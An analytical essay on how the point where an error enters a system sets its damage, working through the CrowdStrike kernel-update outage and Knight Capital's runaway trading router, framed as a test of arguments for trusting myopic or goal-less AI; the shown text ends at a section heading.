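# Where an error enters a system and who makes it: what sets the damage, and what this means for myopic AI

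## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file, which crashed millions of Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital left obsolete code running on a server, and in under an hour the unintended orders cost the firm more than $400 million. In January 2018 a duty officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Nobody involved meant any harm, and none of the errors took any skill. One explanation is that each error entered a larger system at a point where it could affect many things at once, and that this entry point determined the damage, regardless of the intelligence or goals of the person or program that made the error.

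That explanation combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim about access is that moving the same error to another point in the system greatly changes the damage. The claim about actors is that changing the intelligence or goals of whoever acts at a given point changes the damage little.

The three incidents are mostly evidence about access. They show that a careless person or a piece of dead code can do great damage from a well-connected point. They cannot settle the claim about actors, because each incident had only one actor, and a clever, hostile one might have done a hundred times more damage from the same point. Testing that claim requires cases in which different actors acted from about the same point.

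Another problem with reasoning from disasters is that errors caught in time leave less of a record, so the famous cases probably overstate how regularly a slip at a well-connected point becomes a catastrophe. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory of accidents, notes that when investigators find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

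If both claims hold, they undercut one reason for trusting a *myopic* AI, which gives no weight to anything after its current step or episode (the limited period over which its developers reward or evaluate it). They also undercut the argument that a *goal-less* or non-agentic AI can be trusted because it has no aims. Such an AI answers, predicts or carries out operations without pursuing outcomes of its own.

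### A rough accounting of damage

An *access point* is the place in a larger system at which an action takes effect, with the rights and connections that come with that place. The *blast radius* of an action or failure is the full extent of what it can damage before someone or something stops it. Three quantities go into it. *Reach* is how many machines, accounts, markets or people an action at that access point affects, and *depth* is how much it can do to each of them. *Time to stop* is how long the harmful action continues before someone or something halts it. Put together as a rate, they give a crude sum:

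damage = things affected per unit of time × harm to each × time to stop

The number of things hit so far is the rate multiplied by the time, until the action has hit everything within its reach. After that, the number stops growing.

In an invented case, a technician trying to empty a folder of temporary files mistypes its name and deletes the user's documents instead. Each affected user needs eight hours to replace the lost documents. On a single laptop the command finishes within a minute, and the damage is 1 laptop per minute × 8 hours per laptop × 1 minute, or 8 hours of work.

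Now the technician makes the same typing error on a server that manages 10,000 laptops and passes commands to 500 of them a minute. If a colleague notices after six minutes, the damage is 500 × 8 × 6, or 24,000 hours. If nobody notices for twenty minutes, the command has run on all 10,000 laptops and the loss reaches its maximum of 80,000 hours, ten thousand times the damage from the same error on one laptop. A server that sent each command to 50 laptops and then waited for someone to approve the rest would have held the loss to 400 hours.

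The sum is rough in two important ways. Harms that happen together can do more damage than the same harms happening separately. One dead laptop in a hospital is a nuisance, but if all of them die at once, the wards may close. Some harms are also complete as soon as the error reaches someone, so stopping a false warning sooner helps only the people who have not yet read it.

A system's surroundings also affect the damage, sometimes more than anything inside the system. *Accidents, Normal* puts the death toll from the gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, at between 4,000 and 10,000. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. Those conditions are the right wind and people living nearby, without warning, in houses that let the gas in. So the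 claim about access is only plausible if "access point" includes the surroundings. Even then, whether a release becomes a catastrophe depends partly on luck.

The sum also shows how an actor's intelligence or goals could affect the damage. A hostile technician at the same server could choose a worse command, run it at three in the morning when nobody is watching, or use the server to break into machines it does not manage. Each of these actions raises a different term. The claim about actors is a bet that, with access held fixed, such actions usually add little to the damage a blunder would do.

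### Permission, authority and least privilege

A list of what someone may do directly can badly understate what they can bring about. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003), a paper on access control in computer systems, distinguishes *permission* from *authority*. A program's permission covers the actions it may perform on the things it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects it causes through other programs it may interact with.

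In their example, Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends partly on how the permissions are arranged and partly on what Alice does. Similarly, the technician above has permission to use one server but has authority over 10,000 laptops, because the laptops run whatever that server sends.

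An analyst who knows only how permissions are arranged can work out an outer limit on what Bob could ever cause, by assuming that every program does the worst the rules allow. Miller and Shapiro call this limit an arrangement-only bound, and show that knowing how some of the programs actually behave gives a tighter one. The arrangement-only bound is close to the *ceiling* of an access point, which is the worst damage any actor could do from there.

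The ceiling on damage is by definition the same for a fool and a genius, so the claim about actors is about how close each comes to it. Malice can add little where an ordinary accident already does most of the possible damage, but intelligence and goals matter a great deal where the accident does only a thousandth of it. For example, accidentally deleting the documents on 10,000 laptops is bad, but a thief at the same server could have copied them first.

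An actor's authority includes what it can get other programs and people to do, so an actor who can persuade a colleague to do something has more authority than one who can't, even if their permissions are identical. Whether to count that as a difference in access or in the actor is partly a matter of choice, and a careless choice could determine the test's result in advance.

Ordinary software tends to have far more authority than its job requires. Solitaire needs only to draw in its own window, receive the player's input and perhaps save a game. Miller and Shapiro point out that on the widely used operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of the user's authority. It could search the user's email and sell what it found, even when every part of the operating system worked as specified.

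They also compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix system. The command `cp` receives two file names as text, and to open whichever files they name, it must be able to open any file the user can. With `cat`, the user can have the command interpreter open the two files and pass them to `cat`, which then needs access to nothing else. Both commands produce the same copy, but if the system actually limited `cat` to those two files, a bug in `cat` could damage only them, while a bug in `cp` could ruin anything the user can change.

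The rule that follows from this is much older. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it *least privilege*: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their main reason is that the rule "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

They defend a related rule, which requires two separately held keys for a sensitive action, on the ground that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to compromise the information. They list accidents and betrayals together because the same lock protects against both. This resembles the claim about actors, but it is an assumption behind good design and does not show that a careless person and a traitor with the same key do similar damage.

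Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the principle of least privilege is ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro observe that it could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. Authority determines the size of a blast radius. An organisation can trim every account's permissions and still leave one ordinary-looking account whose output ten thousand machines accept without checking it.

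### Tight coupling

The time available to stop an error depends heavily on how the system's parts are connected. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used *tight coupling* to describe designs in which one step triggers the next with little delay, slack or chance to intervene. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts a dam with a university. When one component of a dam fails, nothing isolates the failure, so other components fail too. A university can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

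Understanding what has gone wrong also takes time. Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures coincided. The operators could easily have handled each one on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and it took a newcomer, arriving about two hours into the accident, to see what was wrong. The operators had controls in front of them the whole time, but a stop button lets people stop a system sooner only if they know when to press it.

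Perrow went further and argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with interactions too complex for anyone to foresee, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous of them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity, and overlooked the option of loosening the coupling. Their example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it endangered anyone.

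The claim about access assumes only that how tightly a system is coupled determines how long people have to step in. It does not rely on Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable. If anything, the reply from Dulac and colleagues supports the claim, since it means that designers can reduce the damage from an access point without changing who works there.

### Scharre's damage potential

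The closest earlier statement of the claim comes from military analysis. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, compares the risk of a weapon that picks its own targets with that of a weapon whose targets a person approves. Its central term is *damage potential*, the amount of damage a malfunctioning autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it.

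For weapons, he says it depends on the inherent hazard (what the weapon carries and what it attacks), the time between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition aboard and the geographic reach. These factors fit the sum above fairly well. Hazard corresponds to the harm done to each target and speed to the rate, while ammunition and geographic reach limit the total.

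He then holds the error fixed across four weapons that seek enemy radars with the same sensor and targeting software. In all four, the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Room to search | Wrong targets | Chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | About four and a half minutes of flight, towards a known or likely radar | One per launch | Operator fires no more |
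| Harpy loitering munition | Over two and a half hours, across a wide area | One per launch | Operator launches no more, but may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks approval for each strike | Wide area | One per approval | Operator refuses the next strike |
| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as its ammunition allows | Possibly none until the ammunition runs out |

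This thought experiment isolates the claim about access almost completely, but both drones in it are hypothetical. Scharre's nearest real case is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft within about ten days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human operators contributed to both errors, but they also quickly regained control and halted the system. Scharre argues that a Patriot that nobody could halt could have destroyed many more friendly aircraft. That seems right, though it is still a judgment about something that did not happen.

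Scharre adds that identical systems share identical flaws, so militaries have to consider the damage that all the copies in operation could do together. Thousands of copies of one program may well make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

Scharre says much less about actors. He treats a system's complexity as independent of both its task and the kind of human control over it, and complexity matters in his account mainly because it makes failures harder to predict. That affects how likely an accident is more than how large it can get. But one of his own cases suggests that the actor can also affect the size of the damage. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would not consist of just five missiles, and reported a malfunction.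 Scharre remarks that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. A system that simply passed on the warning would have had the same access point as Petrov but might have caused a nuclear war, although nobody knows how his superiors would have treated a report of a real attack.

Petrov used his intelligence to prevent damage. Scharre discusses enemies who hack a weapon and turn it on its owners, but he does not compare the damage they could do with the damage an ordinary malfunction would do in the same weapon. He discusses artificial general intelligence in a footnote, where he says that such a system might adapt to novel situations as people do and that it would bring "potentially more serious challenges".

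## A faulty security update in the Windows kernel

Scharre compared his four weapons only in theory. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 allows some similar comparisons using real computers, because CrowdStrike released different kinds of updates in different ways and the faulty file did not reach some of the computers running the company's software.

### Kernel mode and user mode

The *kernel* is the central part of an operating system. It controls the hardware and allocates memory to every other program. A *kernel driver* is extra software that runs inside the kernel, with the kernel's privileges. Browsers, word processors and most other programs run in *user mode*, where each program has its own memory and the kernel prevents other programs from accessing it.

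A memory fault happens when software uses an address with no valid memory. If a word processor does this, Windows closes it, and the user loses some unsaved work and reopens the program. Kernel code shares its memory with the rest of the kernel, so a fault there may mean that Windows's own data are corrupt. Windows then halts the whole machine to avoid more damage. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* notes that, on every operating system, kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application".

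Security companies accept this risk because a driver in the kernel can observe every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block an action before it happens. It can load early enough in the boot sequence to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It is also hard to switch off, whereas an intruder with administrator rights can close an antivirus product that runs as an ordinary program.

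### How the update failed

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer, and part of the sensor is a kernel driver. The company can change what the sensor looks for by releasing a new version of the sensor, which means new code, or by sending a small file of detection patterns, called a channel file, for the existing sensor to read.

The file that caused the outage, Channel File 291, was a list of patterns. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such content as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) adds that channel files contain nothing executable, although their names end in ".sys", as driver names do.

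The fault began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20.

The missing value did no harm as long as no pattern used it. A pattern can require a field to match specific text, or it can contain a *wildcard*, which accepts anything, so the sensor does not need to look at the field. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. So did the first patterns the company sent to customers, one in March and three in April.

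On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one of them required specific text in the 21st field. The company's validator, a program that checks pattern files before release, compared the new patterns with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the file passed. CrowdStrike relied on this check and did not first run the new file in one of its own sensors.

Once the file was on a customer's machine, the next notification about a named pipe triggered the crash. The sensor held its 20 values as a list of memory addresses. To find the 21st, the driver read one place past the end of the list, an error called an *out-of-bounds read*. The number there was not a valid address. The code checked whether it was zero, the usual sign of an empty entry. It was not, so the driver read from that address and Windows crashed.

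Restarting often didn't help. The sensor had saved the file to disk and its driver loaded early in the boot sequence, so many machines crashed again before they could fetch a corrected file. At first someone had to go to each machine, restart it and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike later offered a USB disk that did this automatically and, from 22 July, a method that didn't need anyone at the machine.

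An ordinary check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress in September 2024 that the company had not treated these updates as code because they were strictly configuration information (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). That description was accurate, but a driver's behaviour depends on the data it reads as well as on its instructions, and the new data sent this driver down a path that nobody had tested.

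The same assumption left a gap in outside testing. Microsoft's hardware laboratory programme certified each release of the sensor with the channel files that existed at the time, but CrowdStrike sent out new channel files 10 to 12 times a day. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, whoever wrote a channel file had the authority to crash the kernel without having permission to run instructions in it.

### The damage

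CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute between release and withdrawal.

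The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file but did little for those already crashing. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. In the rough sum for damage, the time to stop was 78 minutes, and the harm to each machine could be hours or days of lost use.

The most widely cited estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers only the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, judged that the outage had disrupted about a quarter of these companies and used a model to estimate each industry's losses. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the total consists of lost revenue and extra expenses, with $1.94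 billion of it in healthcare and $0.86 billion in air travel.

Parametrix published its figure on 24 July, before all the machines were working again, and did not count the effects on other businesses that depended on these companies. The worldwide cost was therefore probably higher, though nobody seems to have a good figure for it. A second firm, CyberCube, estimated only insured losses, at $400 million to $1.5 billion according to CIO Dive. Parametrix estimated that $540 million to $1.08 billion of its own total was insured. The two ranges overlap, but they cover different groups of companies, so the overlap is weak support for the $5.4 billion figure.

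The evidence on hospitals is better because researchers were already monitoring them. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports data from a system the team had built to detect ransomware attacks. The system regularly checked whether the internet addresses of American hospitals responded. Immediately after the update, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data showed a disruption. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because one of the team's two scanning methods found 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

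The researchers then looked up 1,098 disrupted services by hand. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including access to scans and fetal monitoring systems. More than half were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

A hospital may have had some internal way of keeping a system running after its address stopped responding, so an unresponsive address does not prove that doctors lost access to the system. The study also covered only hospitals that used one company's health records software, and it did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

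### Separating depth from reach

Two separate decisions allowed an error at this access point to do so much damage. The first was to read the file inside the kernel, where one bad memory address could halt the whole machine. The second was CrowdStrike's decision to send the file to all customers "in one session", as Meyers described it.

If the sensor had read channel files in user mode, the same file would have reached the same 8.5 million machines and caused the same out-of-bounds read, but Windows would have closed part of a security product and kept running. Airline desks and hospital terminals would mostly have gone on working. The machines would also have stayed online, so they could have downloaded a corrected file without anyone visiting them. The main harm would have been a period of weaker protection, which could have been serious if an attacker had been ready to exploit it.

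Microsoft describes a design much like this, in which a small driver collects data and blocks threats from the kernel while the rest of the product, including the part that reads updates, runs in user mode. Microsoft had already moved some of its own complex code, such as the code that reads font files, out of the kernel. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that securing Windows without kernel access would be very difficult, but when a member asked whether kernel access was the only possible way, he answered that it was the industry standard. His objection applies to removing the driver altogether, and does not show that the driver itself has to read every new file.

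Suppose the file had still gone into the kernel, but CrowdStrike had used a *staged rollout*, sending the update to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing went wrong. The driver crashed at the first notification about a named pipe, and Windows programs use named pipes routinely, so the first group would probably have failed within minutes. If that group had contained one per cent of the machines that actually crashed, the damage would have stopped at 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike now tries these files on its own computers first. Had it done so then, there might well have been no crashes outside the company. Meyers testified that this step would have caught the fault. He was defending his employer, but he is probably right, because the fault appeared so quickly.

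Either change would have prevented most of the damage without requiring the engineers to make fewer mistakes. Both ideas were old. At the same hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' Windows machines in 2007. By his account, Symantec then began releasing updates in increments, took code out of the kernel and built a way to restore crashed machines automatically.

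### Comparisons within the case

The machines that were offline during the 78 minutes are the cleanest real comparison. Many of them had the same sensor, with the same missing value, and the same kernel driver as the machines that crashed, but they did not receive the file and did not crash. The depth was the same, and only the reach of the update differed.

The timing may also have affected which machines crashed. The release came just after midnight in New York, when many office laptops would have been off but hospital and airline systems would still have been running. This could partly explain why crashes on less than one per cent of Windows machines caused so much disruption. Microsoft attributes the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by many organisations that run critical services, which is surely a large part of the explanation.

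Mac and Linux machines did not crash either, because the update was for the Windows sensor. This does not show that they would have kept running after a similar mistake in a file of their own.

A mixture of operating systems can still limit the damage to an industry. Of the more than 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported interruptions on the day of the outage, compared with about 300 on an ordinary working day. Some earlier outages produced more than 1,000 reports. Parametrix points out that technology companies mostly run Linux on their cloud servers.

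The earlier channel files reached the same driver by the same route and did no harm. Four of them used the faulty template, and CrowdStrike was sending out 10 to 12 updates a day, or roughly 4,000 a year. So although a well-connected access point makes an error more damaging, it is little guide to how often errors will occur. CrowdStrike seems to have taken its good record as a sign of safety, since it lists the earlier successful releases among its reasons for sending out the July file.

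CrowdStrike released new sensor versions much more carefully than it released channel files. Each version went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. They could not delay channel files this way, so a customer who held back new code still received new patterns at once.

The sensor releases also contained Falcon's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike was therefore cautious with the most sophisticated part of its product but released simple lists of text patterns to everyone at once, although both went to the same machines. If the claim about access is right, this was the wrong way to decide how much caution an update needed.

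But the careful procedure had already missed this error. The code that supplied 20 values instead of 21 was part of a sensor release, and it passed through all of those stages in February without trouble because no pattern yet used the missing value. A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that appear early, but it can easily miss one that only a later event triggers, so the file that triggered this one also needed a staged rollout.

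### What the outage leaves open

A driver in the kernel can do worse damage than this crash, because it can overwrite memory and destroy or steal data. CrowdStrike says this bug allowed only a mistaken read of memory and gave an attacker no way to write to it or take control of the machine. The company had an interest in saying so, but it reports that two outside security firms also examined the question.

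The maximum damage also depends on what the actor can change. Someone who could write only channel files could do less than someone who could rewrite the sensor, because the files contain only patterns to match. Bad patterns could still make the sensor block legitimate programs. The outage does not show how much more damage a deliberate attack through a software update could do.

### The case for fast updates

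CrowdStrike sent its patterns to everyone at once because, as Meyers told the committee, threats sometimes change minute by minute. A customer who waits for an update has no protection from whatever it was meant to detect. Releasing updates in stages therefore reduces the risk from a bad update but adds some risk from a late one. For a fault like the one in July, that trade looks very favourable, because even a short first stage would probably have revealed the problem.

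CrowdStrike now releases channel files in stages, and customers can choose to receive them early, at general release, later or not at all. In November 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that the security companies in its partner programme would have to release all product updates gradually and monitor the results. These changes reduce the number of machines a faulty update reaches, but not how deep in the system it acts.

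Microsoft's work on moving security software out of the kernel still appears unfinished in 2026. The latest clear milestone is a private preview for selected security companies, which Microsoft scheduled for July 2025 in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It is unclear whether any of those companies has since moved its main product into user mode.

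## A trading router connected directly to the exchanges

Knight Capital's error of 1 August 2012 began on one of the firm's own servers and never spread beyond eight, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage on millions of computers that belonged to other organisations. The error still cost Knight more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, because those servers could trade on the stock exchanges with Knight's money and Knight had no adequate check on the orders they sent.

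The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In it, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, settled its case against the firm for breaking the market access rule. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### How orders reach an exchange

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of an American stock exchange. *Market access* is the ability to trade that comes with membership in an exchange or a subscription to a competing electronic venue. Investors without it have to trade through a firm that has it. The rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, describes two ways customers did this electronically. Some brokers passed customers' orders through their own systems first. Others let customers send orders straight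 to the exchange under the broker's identifier, sometimes with no checks. Either way, the broker was legally responsible for the trades.

Knight traded for customers and for itself, and in 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It sent some of its orders to the market through a router called SMARS. A router receives a *parent order* from elsewhere in the firm and fills it by sending one or more *child orders* to the exchanges.

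For example, a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the router finds 300 for sale on one exchange, 500 on another and 200 on a third. It sends a child order to each exchange, counts the shares bought and stops at 1,000. If the count fails, the router keeps buying, and the firm is left owning the shares beyond the 1,000 the customer asked for.

### Old code on one server

Knight's router contained an old function for filling orders, called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, nothing would stop Power Peg once it had filled an order. This did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg.

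In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. It wrote new router code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

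Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. Installing the code in stages was unlikely to expose a problem, because the programme that needed the flag had not yet begun.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. Some orders for early trading caused an internal system to send e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 before the opening and did not act on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

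When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 1,480 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of trading.

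The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The SEC found that some other traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Some of the money Knight lost therefore probably went to others, unlike the hours that hospitals and airlines lost in the CrowdStrike outage.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which may have seemed sensible because it was that code's first day of real use. But the new code had kept the flag from starting Power Peg on those servers, so after its removal flagged orders started Power Peg there too. The SEC doesn't say when the staff made this change, so it is unclear how much of the loss it caused. They were trying to limit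 the damage, but their change affected the market as directly as the original fault did.

### The position of the checks

Knight had controls against mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some customers' orders inside the firm. All of them acted before an order reached the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so there was no reason for these controls to stop them. The error arose afterwards, when the router turned the parent orders into child orders, and Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market.

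The SEC suggested a simple check, comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. A program could do this without any information about Power Peg or the flag. For each parent order, it would only need to add the shares already traded to those in child orders still waiting, and stop the router if the total was larger than the customer's order.

Knight had one existing control that affected child orders. It limited how far a parent order's price could be from the best price in the market, and the resulting child orders inherited the limit. But the control allowed any number of repeated orders at ordinary prices. It also did not apply to orders that, like the 212 orders, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

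If a customer's faulty program had instead sent Knight the same flood of orders, they would have had to pass through the earlier controls, which might have stopped them. This is the main reason to think the error's position mattered so much, but it is not certain, because the SEC does not describe those controls in detail and criticised Knight for failing to review whether it could reject duplicate orders.

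A missing check can be very expensive even when no fast program is involved. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow Mizuho to cancel the resulting trade. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the proposed version of its rule, argued that an automatic comparison with the market price would have blocked the order.

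Lime Brokerage (2008), a broker for automated traders, put Mizuho's loss at $350 million and cited it as an example of runaway order placement. That description seems wrong, because the loss came from one order entered by hand. The case is better evidence of the harm a missing check can do, since that single order cost about three-quarters as much as Knight's 4 million trades.

A check can also be too far from the source of the error. FTEN (2009), a company that sold risk controls to trading firms, pointed out that an exchange's own checks covered only the orders sent to that exchange. If a program traded badly on several exchanges at once, none of them could see the total. Knight's router sent child orders to more than one venue, so the natural place for a check was just after the router, before the orders went to different venues.

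Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. The SEC found that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said that firms have to consider this for every component of every system. Knight could have done so without knowing that the Power Peg code was broken.

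### A $2 million limit that stopped nothing

The unwanted positions collected in an internal account called the 33 Account. Among other things, this account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which is the value of the shares it held plus the value of those it had sold short. But Knight had not connected this limit to the system for sending orders, so the router kept trading after the account exceeded it.

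Knight relied on people to enforce the limit. Its monitoring program showed positions only after the trades were made, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw a large position building in the account when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

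By a rough calculation, an automatic limit that stopped the router when the account reached $2 million might have held Knight's loss to nearly $140,000. The long and short positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average increase of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate the account would have reached the limit in about 0.8 seconds, and Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second.

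Knight might have needed a higher limit for ordinary business. The same arithmetic gives these results:

| Limit that stops the router | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| No automatic limit (what happened) | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million |

These estimates assume that the account was empty at the start, that the position grew steadily, and that Knight lost the same amount, about seven cents, on every dollar of it. They also assume that the limit worked instantly and that no orders already sent to the exchanges went through afterwards.

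The position almost certainly did not grow steadily, because the fault spread from one server to eight. That changes the time needed to reach each limit but not the estimated loss, which depends only on the size of the position. The assumed loss of seven cents on every dollar is probably too pessimistic for small positions, since a $2 million position would have moved prices much less than a $6.65 billion one. Delays in applying a limit would increase the loss, but a full minute's delay would have added only about $10 million at the average rate.

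False alarms are the more serious difficulty. The account held trades from several sources, so a $2 million limit that automatically shut down the router might have interrupted legitimate trading on a busy day. Knight would have had to separate the sources or choose a higher limit. But even the $200 million limit in the table would have prevented about 97 per cent of the loss, so the limit didn't need to be precise.

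One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that automatically stopped trading when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. So the firm could build such a control but had not applied one to the router.

### The test-data error of October 2011

Ten months earlier, Knight had made another mistake that reached the market. It used test data to rehearse its disaster recovery plan over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automatic quotes (offers to buy or sell at stated prices). This cost nearly $7.5 million. The loss in August 2012 was about 60 times larger, though neither error took any skill to make.

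Too many other things differed for this comparison to show that the router was a much more dangerous access point. The test data produced bad prices, while the router repeated orders at ordinary prices. A quote leads to a trade only if someone accepts it, whereas the router sent orders to be filled. The SEC also does not say how long the bad quotes lasted or how many stocks they covered. If the desk's staff noticed within a minute, most of the difference could be due to how long each error lasted.

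After the first error, Knight changed the quoting system to stop providing quotes after a trade, restricted it to market hours, and added a check of the test data to a list. The first change stopped the system automatically based on what it had done in the market, whatever the cause. Knight did not consider whether its other systems needed something similar. The SEC concluded that the firm had tried only to prevent that exact problem from happening again.

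### Estimates made before Knight's loss

Regulators and brokers had already worked out what a faulty trading program might do. In its proposed rule of January 2010, the SEC imagined one that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detected the problem for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC repeated the example in the final rule and said that checks on orders before they reached the exchange could prevent such an error.

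The SEC's estimate was reasonable about speed but far too low for the time needed to stop the program. The imagined program sent orders worth $6 million a second, while Knight's positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, though the two figures measure different things because some orders never lead to trades. The SEC allowed two minutes for detection, but Knight's router ran for about 45 minutes. At the average rates, stopping it after two minutes would have left Knight with a position of about $300 million and a loss of about $20 million.

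For the speed of trading, the SEC cited a letter from Lime Brokerage (2009). Lime used a more cautious example of only 100 orders a second, but gave more thought to what stopping a program would involve. A broker whose customer traded directly on Nasdaq under the broker's name had to log on to a website, find the order and cancel it. Lime thought this would take at least two minutes, and more realistically five, after the broker knew about the problem. In those five minutes, the program would have sent another 30,000 orders.

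An earlier case had shown that a warning might not be enough. According to the SEC, an exchange sent another broker, Southwest Securities, alerts during the day that a firm trading through it had far exceeded its credit limits. Southwest's controls were too weak for it to respond in time, and the trading continued for the rest of the day. Southwest reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million as a result.

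Knight's staff could see the position growing from the moment the market opened, but they could not tell from this which system to switch off. The SEC concluded that they needed clear instructions about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses before anyone found the old code.

### The cost of checking every order

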